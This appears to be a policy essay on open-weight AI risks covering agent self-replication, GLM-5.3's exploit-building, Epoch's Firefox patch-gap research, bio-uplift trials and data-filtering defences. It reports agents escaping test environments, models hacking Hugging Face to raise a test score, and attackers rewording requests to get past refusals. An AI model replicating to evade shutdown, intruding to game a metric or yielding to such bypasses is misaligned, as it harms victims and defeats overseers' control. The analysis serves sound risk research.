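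An agent could get around this problem by copying itself. If each copy sets up more than one other, on average, before someone shuts it down, the number of copies will tend to grow even if none of them lasts long. If the average is below one, the copies will die out.

Open weights make it easier for an agent to copy itself. An agent built on GLM-5.3 can download its own weights from a public website, while one built on a closed model would have to steal its weights or keep paying for access through an account that the developer can close. The open-weight agent still needs a powerful machine for each copy, and either the money to rent one or the skill to break into one and stay unnoticed.

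In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for this danger, which it calls rogue replication. It concluded that the risk would stay low during another six months of development if trends held, but said it could not rule out a sudden jump. It based its conclusion on an aggressive extrapolation of its time horizons, the model's written reasoning and information from OpenAI.

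Those six months ended in May 2026. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so the extrapolation, if it was sound, should cover them until some time between September and December. It applies less well to them, because METR assessed a model that OpenAI could monitor and switch off. A hostile operator could also get an open-weight agent past the hardest part by renting the first machines and paying the first bills, then leaving it to run.

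## Cyberattacks after the release of GLM-5.3

The first real test of the dispute came in August 2026, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. Its hacking ability was close to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because it feared how criminals might use it. People on both sides had already predicted the effects of an open-weight equivalent.

### Predictions about an open Mythos

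A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider can abuse, and an exploit is the code that abuses it. Building an exploit used to take a lot of time and expertise, so many known flaws went unused. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because the company expected other developers to catch up.

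Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, collected some of that week's predictions. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" (exploits for flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about), followed by chaos. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, made the more modest forecast that over the next few months, attackers would make more use of known flaws that people had not yet patched.

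None of these predictions includes a number, so they are hard to score. But a few months of ordinary crime at a higher rate would confirm Chmura's prediction, and perhaps Mowshowitz's, but not Wiblin's.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

As late as July, open-weight models had a clear weakness in building serious exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could build exploits for 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Kimi K3 never built the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any command on the victim's machine, while the best closed models built 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack, in one of its ten runs, but the network's designers had deliberately left a way through.

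Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, Axios reported. By the company's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 54.4% at building exploits, well below the 78.0% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

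Outside testers also found a large improvement. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it had produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

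Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. But of the three protections, only the training to refuse comes with the downloaded weights. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

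### Firefox exploits for $1,000

When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its browser Firefox, it often publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. An attacker can read the correction, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Security researchers call the time between the fix's publication and the update's arrival the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. Epoch AI gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out.

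The model built a web page that took a file from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it and sent the file to the attacker. The user didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and cost about $1,000 in computing for each. Epoch allowed up to 48 hours per exploit, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox has about 200 million users. A real attacker could use the same method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

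The $1,000 covers only the last stage of the work, so it is roughly what another exploit costs someone who already has a working method. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, or about $17,000 per version, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of this but would still have to pay for some trial and error.

The six successes are also not fully independent. All the attacks on the most recent versions used a second, unpublished flaw to get past protections that the first left in place. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October, so an attacker who starts now needs another flaw to replace it. Epoch also spent around another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and they all failed. Better prompts or a stronger model might have succeeded, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1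 Pro a few days later. But in October, the model's ability still limited what an attacker could do to Chrome.

Epoch met no refusals from any company that hosted the model for it, including Z.ai, which could have used its screening and monitoring on its own service. The team had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do.

Defenders can narrow the patch gap without making any model weaker. Firefox now ships updates every week. If an exploit takes two days to build and the fix reaches users a week after its code is published, even someone who updates at once is exposed for five days. If Mozilla shipped the fix within two days, that person would be protected before the exploit was ready. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could chain together the flaws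 they fix. Open-source programs are the most exposed, though Anthropic has shown that Mythos can also recover the clues needed for an exploit from updates to Windows, whose code is not public.

### Who benefits from these findings

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think GLM-5.3 is dangerous, while Z.ai benefits if they think it is powerful. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that Z.ai's share price rose more than 2,000% between its January stock-market listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for coming close to the American models, but fell 3.6% on the day the company announced GLM-5.3.

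Both companies therefore have a reason to describe the model's hacking skills as formidable, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals with opposite interests would be. Epoch and the government institutes have no model to sell, and their results support the same conclusion, although CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. Anthropic's interest is more of a problem for its findings on safeguards, because it compared a rival's product with its own. Epoch's experience supports Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3 but provides no evidence of how well Claude's safeguards work.

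### Lambert's claim that an open Mythos would have been fine

On 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3 became publicly available to download, Lambert published an essay called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". He argued that the model had crossed the threshold set by Mythos and that there was little public evidence of any change. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. He thought his opponents had in effect predicted that current open-weight models would cripple cyber infrastructure, and that they were "set up to be wrong".

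This differs from his April argument in Interconnects, which relied on a long delay before open models caught up and on the high cost of running them. The delay turned out to be less than five months, and Epoch's final attacks cost $1,000 each. By October he accepted that the capability was available and argued that the world could cope with it, which requires evidence that targets are resilient rather than evidence that models are weak.

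His evidence does not support the part about April very well. An attacker with Mythos in April would have faced software that still had the flaws defenders later found through Project Glasswing. If things stayed fairly calm after GLM-5.3, that may be partly because defenders had a head start, which they would have lost if Mythos had been open from the beginning. It is hard to say how much the head start helped, because defenders may not have fixed every flaw they found.

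Thirty-nine days is also a short time in which to notice a rise in crime. Suppose that investigators normally learn of 500 serious break-ins a month, and that chance alone moves the number by about 22 in either direction. Now suppose a new model leads to 100 more break-ins a month, and investigators learn of a quarter of them within the first month. They would see 25 extra cases, which is about as many as the ordinary variation. If the model had doubled the number of break-ins, they would see 125 extra cases, which would be hard to miss. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the quiet first month in Lambert's evidence is a reason to doubt that attacks rose enormously, but not much of a reason to doubt that they rose by a fifth.

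Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in computer security, writes in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers can already breach most networks when they choose to. When his employers hired people to test their defences by breaking in, the testers succeeded to an alarming degree. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, he argues, AI would already have produced a surge of breaches, and he doesn't see one. This is a reason to expect no flood of attacks from AI, but it isn't reassuring about security overall. It means that defences were already so poor that attackers had good substitutes for a capable model.

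### Black October

Later that month, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call it Black October. One of the flaws, PHP2Shell, affected PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Another was in GitLab, a service that companies use to store and build their software. The makers of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models, reported a security incident on 21 October. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert describes the month in his essay of 30 October and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the people who respond to such emergencies were under strain.

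However, disclosures can rise without a rise in attacks. If defenders use AI to search old code, they will find and announce more flaws, and a chart of disclosures will climb steeply even if nobody is breaking in. The chart would look much the same if attackers were finding flaws and defenders were discovering them only afterwards. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how many of the flaws attackers had used before a fix was available. Disclosures also lead to attacks, because attackers can work from a published fix until users install it. A month with unusually many fixes therefore gives anyone with Epoch's method more opportunities to attack.

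Cryptocurrency thefts are also weak evidence of GLM-5.3's effect. Lambert points out that the industry has a very long history of them, and a large one would not have been surprising in a year without GLM-5.3. The links accompanying *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert's 2026 podcast with Florian Brand, include an update from the security analyst John Hultquist that PHP2Shell "hasn't caused a disaster yet".

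On 30 October Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what he now called a forced change in how the industry works with software, and he expected the change to be expensive. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not ruin. He wrote that the chaos Mowshowitz had expected was so far confined to companies running large digital products, but that this could change.

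The revision changed his wording more than his forecast, since he had predicted more incidents from the start. But the word "fine" had obscured the large difference between technology companies working overtime and public infrastructure failing. By the end of October, two months after the release, there was good evidence that companies were working overtime, but the disaster Wiblin had described had not happened.

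### Why nobody can say which model did it

Lambert was looking for evidence of harm from open-weight models, but he doesn't trace any of the October incidents to GLM-5.3 or any other model. The closest thing to an attribution came in August, when Axios reported that researchers at Dream, a security company, had found open-source AI agents at work in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The researchers announced this in the week that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, about two weeks before anyone could download the model. It is also unclear whether "open-source" described the agents' models or only their harness, and an open-source harness can run a closed model.

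The lack of attacks attributed to open-weight models is weak evidence that attackers aren't using them. Victims can recover malicious files and a record of the commands that ran on their machines, but these don't normally identify the model that wrote them. The developer of a closed model has its own records of what customers asked for, and Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies who misused Claude. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own hardware, only they have those records. Most public cases would therefore involve closed models even if criminals used both kinds equally.

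Attributing a cyberattack can take a lot of luck, as one of the best-documented cases shows. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The research group OALABS knows which models he used because it received a copy of the working files he had left on a hacked machine. He had also edited his CV there, which gave the researchers his full name and LinkedIn profile. A more careful attacker would probably not have left this evidence.

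The case also shows that refusals can be unreliable. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the model went ahead after the man reworded the request less aggressively and stressed that he had permission to do the work. His instructions were often vague, but Claude looked for exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote the exploits and collected the data. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run himself.

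If so, attackers did not need GLM-5.3 for ordinary break-ins, and closed models that help with them are not much harder to get than open ones. But an analyst quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said in June, before GLM-5.3 was released, that most of the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were poor and that attackers' skill lagged behind their desire.

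Attackers may not need their own hardware. Lambert and Brand's podcast links to two services that sell online access to models with their refusals removed. Using such a service is much easier than running the weights privately, but it is riskier for a criminal because the company could keep records and hand them to investigators.

### An attack without an attacker

In the most widely discussed AI break-in of the summer, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without a hostile operator. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, so they had no harmful request to refuse.

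Within weeks, Anthropic and independent security researchers also revealed agents that had left their test environments and hacked into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The researchers' case involved Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Harm therefore requires capability but not hostile intent. ChaosGPT was instructed to destroy humanity but never broke into anything, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to raise a test score.

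Open weights could make such accidents harder to contain. OpenAI can switch off its own models, and it knows what they were doing. If a hobbyist's agent escapes in the same way, its owner may not notice, and nobody else can switch off the model.

### Whether open models help defenders more

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in after closed American models declined to help, and this has become the standard example of why defenders need open-weight models. According to The Next Web, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Z.ai makes a similar case for its own products, saying that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel.

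Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, he says, but a hospital can't. Each is right about some targets. One fix to Firefox can protect 200 million people within days, but when a hospital can't install a fix, releasing it only helps attackers find the flaw.

Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will handle malicious code, but they could get one without it being available to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both let organisations register to use their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Hugging Face had registered before the attack, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

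Saxe would answer that registration reaches too few people. He wants junior security staff at ordinary companies, students and volunteers who maintain free software to have access to the best models, because people like them developed many of the techniques defenders use now. He hopes every security engineer will eventually have a hundred agents finding and fixing flaws. He also points out that people raised the same fears about Metasploit, a free collection of tools for breaking into computers, and that defenders benefited from it.

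The comparison with Metasploit is weaker for agents, because Metasploit leaves much of the work to its user. The man in Addis Ababa gave vague instructions and the model did most of the rest. A tool that carries out an attack helps unskilled people much more than one that requires its user to understand the attack, and there are many more unskilled people than skilled ones. Saxe's argument still gives some reason not to restrict models that are already public. GLM-5.2 will remain available to attackers, so making it harder for defenders to use would help nobody.

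Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall, which seems right given how little anyone knows about what attackers are doing. Attackers can also benefit from a new model sooner than defenders, because an exploit is useful as soon as it works, while a fix has to be written and installed first. Even if defenders gain more in the end, attackers could have the advantage in the months after a model is released.

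### From a working exploit to mass harm

The Firefox exploit was a serious piece of work, but an attacker who had it would still be far from causing a catastrophe. Lambert points out that the attacker still has to get people to visit the page. Suppose that 100,000 people do, that 3% of them use a vulnerable version of Firefox, and that 1% of those users have a password that gives access to something valuable. The attacker then has 30 useful passwords. Some of the accounts will require a second form of identification. For the others, the attacker has to log in without raising an alarm, find something worth stealing or damaging, and finish before somebody notices.

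Speeding up one of these stages may not increase the number of attacks, because attackers can complete only as many as their slowest stage allows. The table shows this with invented monthly figures for a gang that breaks into companies and demands ransoms.

| Stage | Without AI | With cheap exploits | With agents at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies the gang can get into | 12 | 100 | 100 |
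| Networks it can search and lock | 8 | 8 | 30 |
| Ransoms it can negotiate and collect | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Completed attacks | 6 | 6 | 15 |

An unlimited supply of exploits changes nothing for this gang, which is how Saxe explains the missing surge. But the number of attacks more than doubles when agents help with every task. Saxe worries about this in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, where he writes that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, and that privately run agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. He imagines criminals managing teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in between trips to the coffee machine. It is therefore consistent for him to be alarmed by a cheaper model that nobody can monitor but not by one that builds exploits.

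By this reasoning, the multistage attacks that Pogorelec reported matter more than GLM-5.3's browser exploits, because they show that the model can sometimes carry out the middle stages of an attack and not just the beginning.

Police can also slow the later stages, whichever model a gang uses. In June an international operation took down 106 servers and web domains belonging to SocGholish, a network that infected computers through fake software updates. Uren compares such operations to mowing a lawn, because many criminal services come back within months. But the criminals must spend time and money rebuilding, and they become more suspicious of one another.

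An attacker who wants only to cause damage doesn't need to collect a ransom. In the table, that attacker's limit rises from 8 networks to 30 once agents help with everything, so destructive attackers might gain more from capable agents than thieves do. But locking the files of 30 ordinary companies costs the companies money and rarely kills anyone. To cause deaths on a large scale, an attacker would have to disable essential services such as hospitals, electricity or water in many places at once, and keep them down for longer than the staff can manage by hand.

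A worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, could get around some of these obstacles because the attacker wouldn't have to reach each victim separately. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploit could not spread that way because every victim had to open the attacker's page, and a browser update would protect everyone who hadn't yet opened the page.

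## Biological weapons and the limits of advice

An agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself because it only has to work with software. With a biological weapon, it can mostly only give advice, and a person still has to get the materials and do the laboratory work. Few people try to build one, and most of them fail. But a contagious pathogen could kill millions after a single release, whereas the cyberattacks of 2026 mainly cost companies money.

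With stakes that high, even a small chance of success matters. Suppose that ten people a year make a serious attempt. Each needs a sound plan, the right materials and enough skill, and has a one-in-ten chance of getting each. One attempt in a thousand then succeeds. If an agent guarantees a sound plan, one in a hundred succeeds, or about one attack every ten years. If each attack kills a million people, the average toll rises from 10,000 deaths a year to 100,000. These figures are invented, but they show how the barriers an agent can't remove could keep attacks rare even though its advice makes them ten times as likely.

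Attempted biological attacks are too rare for researchers to work out from past cases how much AI helps. They instead test what models know and run experiments with volunteers.

### What a download leaves out

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. A state or a trained scientist starts with most of the rungs in place, while a novice has few. AI can add rungs such as information, planning and troubleshooting, but it can't supply biological materials or a laboratory. It also can't easily supply tacit knowledge, the know-how people get from practice, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy.

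The same advice helps some people more than others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain information but still lack skill and equipment, while organised groups can pool both and turn advice into results. States gain least in relative terms because they are already so capable, though a small improvement to a large programme may matter more than a large improvement in a novice's ability. An insider at a laboratory has already passed the checks that would stop an outsider.

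CSIS describes a recent project in which researchers used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed expert staff, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is better evidence of how AI can help a capable laboratory than of how it can help a hostile beginner.

Governments can also make the materials for biological weapons harder to get, without regulating AI models. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check who is buying and what they have ordered. The American government published a framework for these checks in 2023, but a revision due in August 2025 was still unfinished when CSIS wrote about it a year later.

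### Models that beat the experts on paper

SecureBio writes some of the most widely used biology tests for AI. A typical question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. The model gets the mark only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Human experts are scored the same way and may look things up, but may not ask colleagues or an AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on one of these tests, even on questions in their own specialities.

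Open-weight models now perform well above the experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open-weight models on four tests.

| Test | Expert reference score | Best open-weight score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59% | Kimi K3 |
| Practical virology (text questions only) | 21% | 56% | GLM-5.2 |
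| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | Beam |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 48% | Kimi K3 |

Even the weakest of the 13 scored 48% on the human-pathogen test. These scores would be alarming if lack of knowledge were all that kept people from making biological weapons.

But specialists write the questions, and they describe each problem in exactly the right terms. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could draw on the models' knowledge. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet, and 47 people who could program did longer computer-based tasks. The models dated from mid-2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest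 tasks.

Novices answered about 5% of the questions correctly with the internet alone and about 17% with the models. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts without it. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. About 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so refusals by closed models were already a weak barrier to such questions in mid-2025.

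Written plans show a similar gain. CSIS cites a British government study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten people could write a feasible protocol with only the internet, about one in three could with the model. The study did not require participants to make their protocols work.

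### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether novices can make such plans work comes from a trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran in the summer of 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the external filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Earlier hands-on studies, including some from 2025, were short or had ten or fewer participants.

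Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, and graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial around completion rates of about 40% and 19%. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even where no more of them finished. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

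People who think capability is the limit can fairly cite this result, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect looks unlikely for those models, but a modest effect looks more likely than no effect.

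The trial was also easier than a real attempt because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, without combining them into one project. A novice making a real attempt would probably do worse, with or without AI.

If the AI group failed because participants lacked manual skill, better models may not help much, but if the models gave bad advice, the next generation may fix the problem. In November 2026, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published a new analysis of participants' chat records and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on one task, in which participants had to choose the right ingredients and method on a computer before doing any laboratory work.

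By the new count, 29 people in the AI group started the laboratory work with a plan that could have succeeded. The original study had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several ingredients, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate in the laboratory was as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The lower rate had suggested that hands-on work was the main obstacle.

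If better advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan despite poor advice may also have been the most capable in the laboratory. It also covers only one task. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore good evidence about models from mid-2025 but much weaker evidence about later ones.

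### The open-weight models of late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly a year ahead in general ability of the models most of the trial's participants used. A similar laboratory trial with models of this generation would be far more informative than another exam. Reflection AI reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

For Beam, it ran a small planning exercise instead. Twenty people without scientific training each had five hours to plan how to recreate a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert graded the plans against 14 criteria. Eight of the Kimi K3 users and nine of the Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined score.

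Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The exercise can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group using only the internet, so nobody knows how much either model added. The sample was also very small. If one person in a group of ten does well, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Most novices got nowhere in five hours, but the one who scored 56 matters more than the median because the potential harm is so large.

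Beam's lower scores may not reflect weaker knowledge. It did about as well as Kimi K3 on the two tests of practical work with viruses and pathogens, but it refuses more often. Reflection tested all 13 models on 398 high-risk biology requests. Beam refused 65% of them, gpt-oss 61% and Meta's Muse Glimmer 77%. None of the other ten refused more than 36%. If refusals held back the people using Beam, an attacker could remove the refusals. Most of the other models already answer most such requests as released, so an attacker would have less to remove.

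Reflection also tested agents on computer tasks related to ordering DNA, including one about getting past the sellers' screening. Graders gave the best model an average of 46% of the available marks. Nobody ordered any DNA, the test covered only ten sequences, and the graders were AI models, so real orders might well fail. Still, the result suggests that screening needs to change as agents improve.

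Reflection judged Beam's biological risk to be limited partly because other open-weight models are equally capable. Meta used the same reasoning in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which found a new model no more dangerous than gpt-oss and two others. By November, Reflection's main comparison was Kimi K3, a much stronger model than gpt-oss, so the baseline had risen a long way without anyone deciding that the new level was safe.

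### When closed models got stronger safeguards

Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making or using biological weapons. In July, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes both decisions, along with Google DeepMind's warning that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's own critical level within months.

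With a lag of four months, open-weight models would have matched Claude Opus 4 in about September 2025 and ChatGPT Agent in about November. Capability in biology may not follow the general lag exactly; in August 2025, the retrained gpt-oss was still below OpenAI's "High" level. But even with a lag of a year, open-weight models would have passed both closed models by July 2026. By December, people could download models more capable than those that had led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards, and run them without safeguards.

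These dates are weaker evidence of danger than they may seem, because Anthropic and OpenAI acted when they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous. In the Active Site trial, which began a month after Anthropic's decision, participants who could use Claude Opus 4 without the external filters did not do much better on average than people with only the internet. The precaution was probably stricter than necessary for novices using models of that level. But both companies have kept their safeguards as their models improved, and open-weight models have improved too.

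The safeguards also include measures that no open-weight release can copy. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that a version of that closed model rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening when its external filters were off, but always refused them with the full safeguards on. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused all the requests. The tests found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models, though the model remained highly capable.

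Developers of closed models can also monitor how people use them over time. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. Such research isn't necessarily part of a weapons programme, so the scientists may not have been would-be attackers, but they already had some of the skill that novices lack. If any of them had used a downloaded model instead, Anthropic could not have seen what they were doing with it.

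### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that still work after someone downloads a model. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers sometimes cite this filtering to justify publishing weights.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. A simple program flagged about 8% of the documents in the collection, each containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, the team removed all the flagged documents. In another, a small AI model read some of them and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biology related to weapons.

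The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. Such retraining usually defeats safeguards that developers add after training within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps, the strongest resistance anyone had shown.

However, 10,000 steps cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable text could reverse the filtering for less than $100, with one training run costing about $50. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 15 times as many parameters in each calculation, so the same run would cost roughly $750, plus the expense of handling a much larger model.

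Maiwald and colleagues also tried filtering the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins hurt the larger models more, as a defender would hope. But retraining on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost ability and cost about $80 for the largest model.

These estimates assume that the attacker already has the missing material. Collecting it could be the hardest part for a novice, who may not recognise what is relevant. A specialist could collect it more easily but needs the model less. But a specialist could retrain a model once and post it for others to use, as people already do with copies that have had their refusals removed.

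Newer methods may make it more expensive to restore knowledge that developers have kept out of a model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also trained the model to do badly on the unwanted subject. Undoing this took more than 20 times as much retraining text as undoing filtering alone. They used a model with a billion parameters and ordinary medical writing, so the result may not carry over to weapons or to large models. If it did, an attack that now costs $50 would cost $1,000. That would deter someone with a casual interest, but probably not a group that had already bought laboratory equipment.

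Filtering can also fail without any retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant passage, it answered questions about the passage well, so an agent that can search the web or read a folder of papers could recover some of what the filter removed. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped the model from using the passage this way. But no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

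Filtering still has some use. The team wrote those questions so that someone without training could answer them from the passage, so the test shows only that a filtered model can find answers in a text it is given. Working out why an experiment failed takes a wide background that no single paper supplies, and the test doesn't show that the model could do this. If an agent can find a document by searching, a person can often find it too. Filtering is probably most effective against someone who would otherwise have relied entirely on asking the model, and does little against someone who already has the right papers and knows how to use them.

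### Whether a small disaster would come first

Scott Alexander's case for waiting depends on politics as well as biology. In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that the public hates preparing for threats but loves reacting to them, citing the September 11 attacks, Covid and the Hugging Face break-in. He would therefore put political effort into prevention only where the first attack would leave no chance to learn from it. He thinks that a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that test, because the AI would hide until it was ready, but that bioterrorism doesn't. Most of the classic biological agents don't scale, so he expects attacks to become twice as deadly, and provoke a ban on open weights, before they become a thousand times as deadly.

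The argument is plausible for a poison or a germ that doesn't spread from person to person, since twice as much skill may mean roughly twice as many victims. But if a disease is contagious and each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one case ends after about ten, while at 1.1 it can keep growing. A slightly more competent attacker could therefore go from a failure that hardly anyone notices to an epidemic, without a smaller outbreak in between as a warning.

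If AI made attacks twice as deadly, the change might still go unnoticed, because the median attack on Alexander's list killed nobody. Early help from AI might look more like the Active Site trial, where people with AI got further but did not finish more often. The news would not report that an attacker had failed at the fourth step instead of the second.

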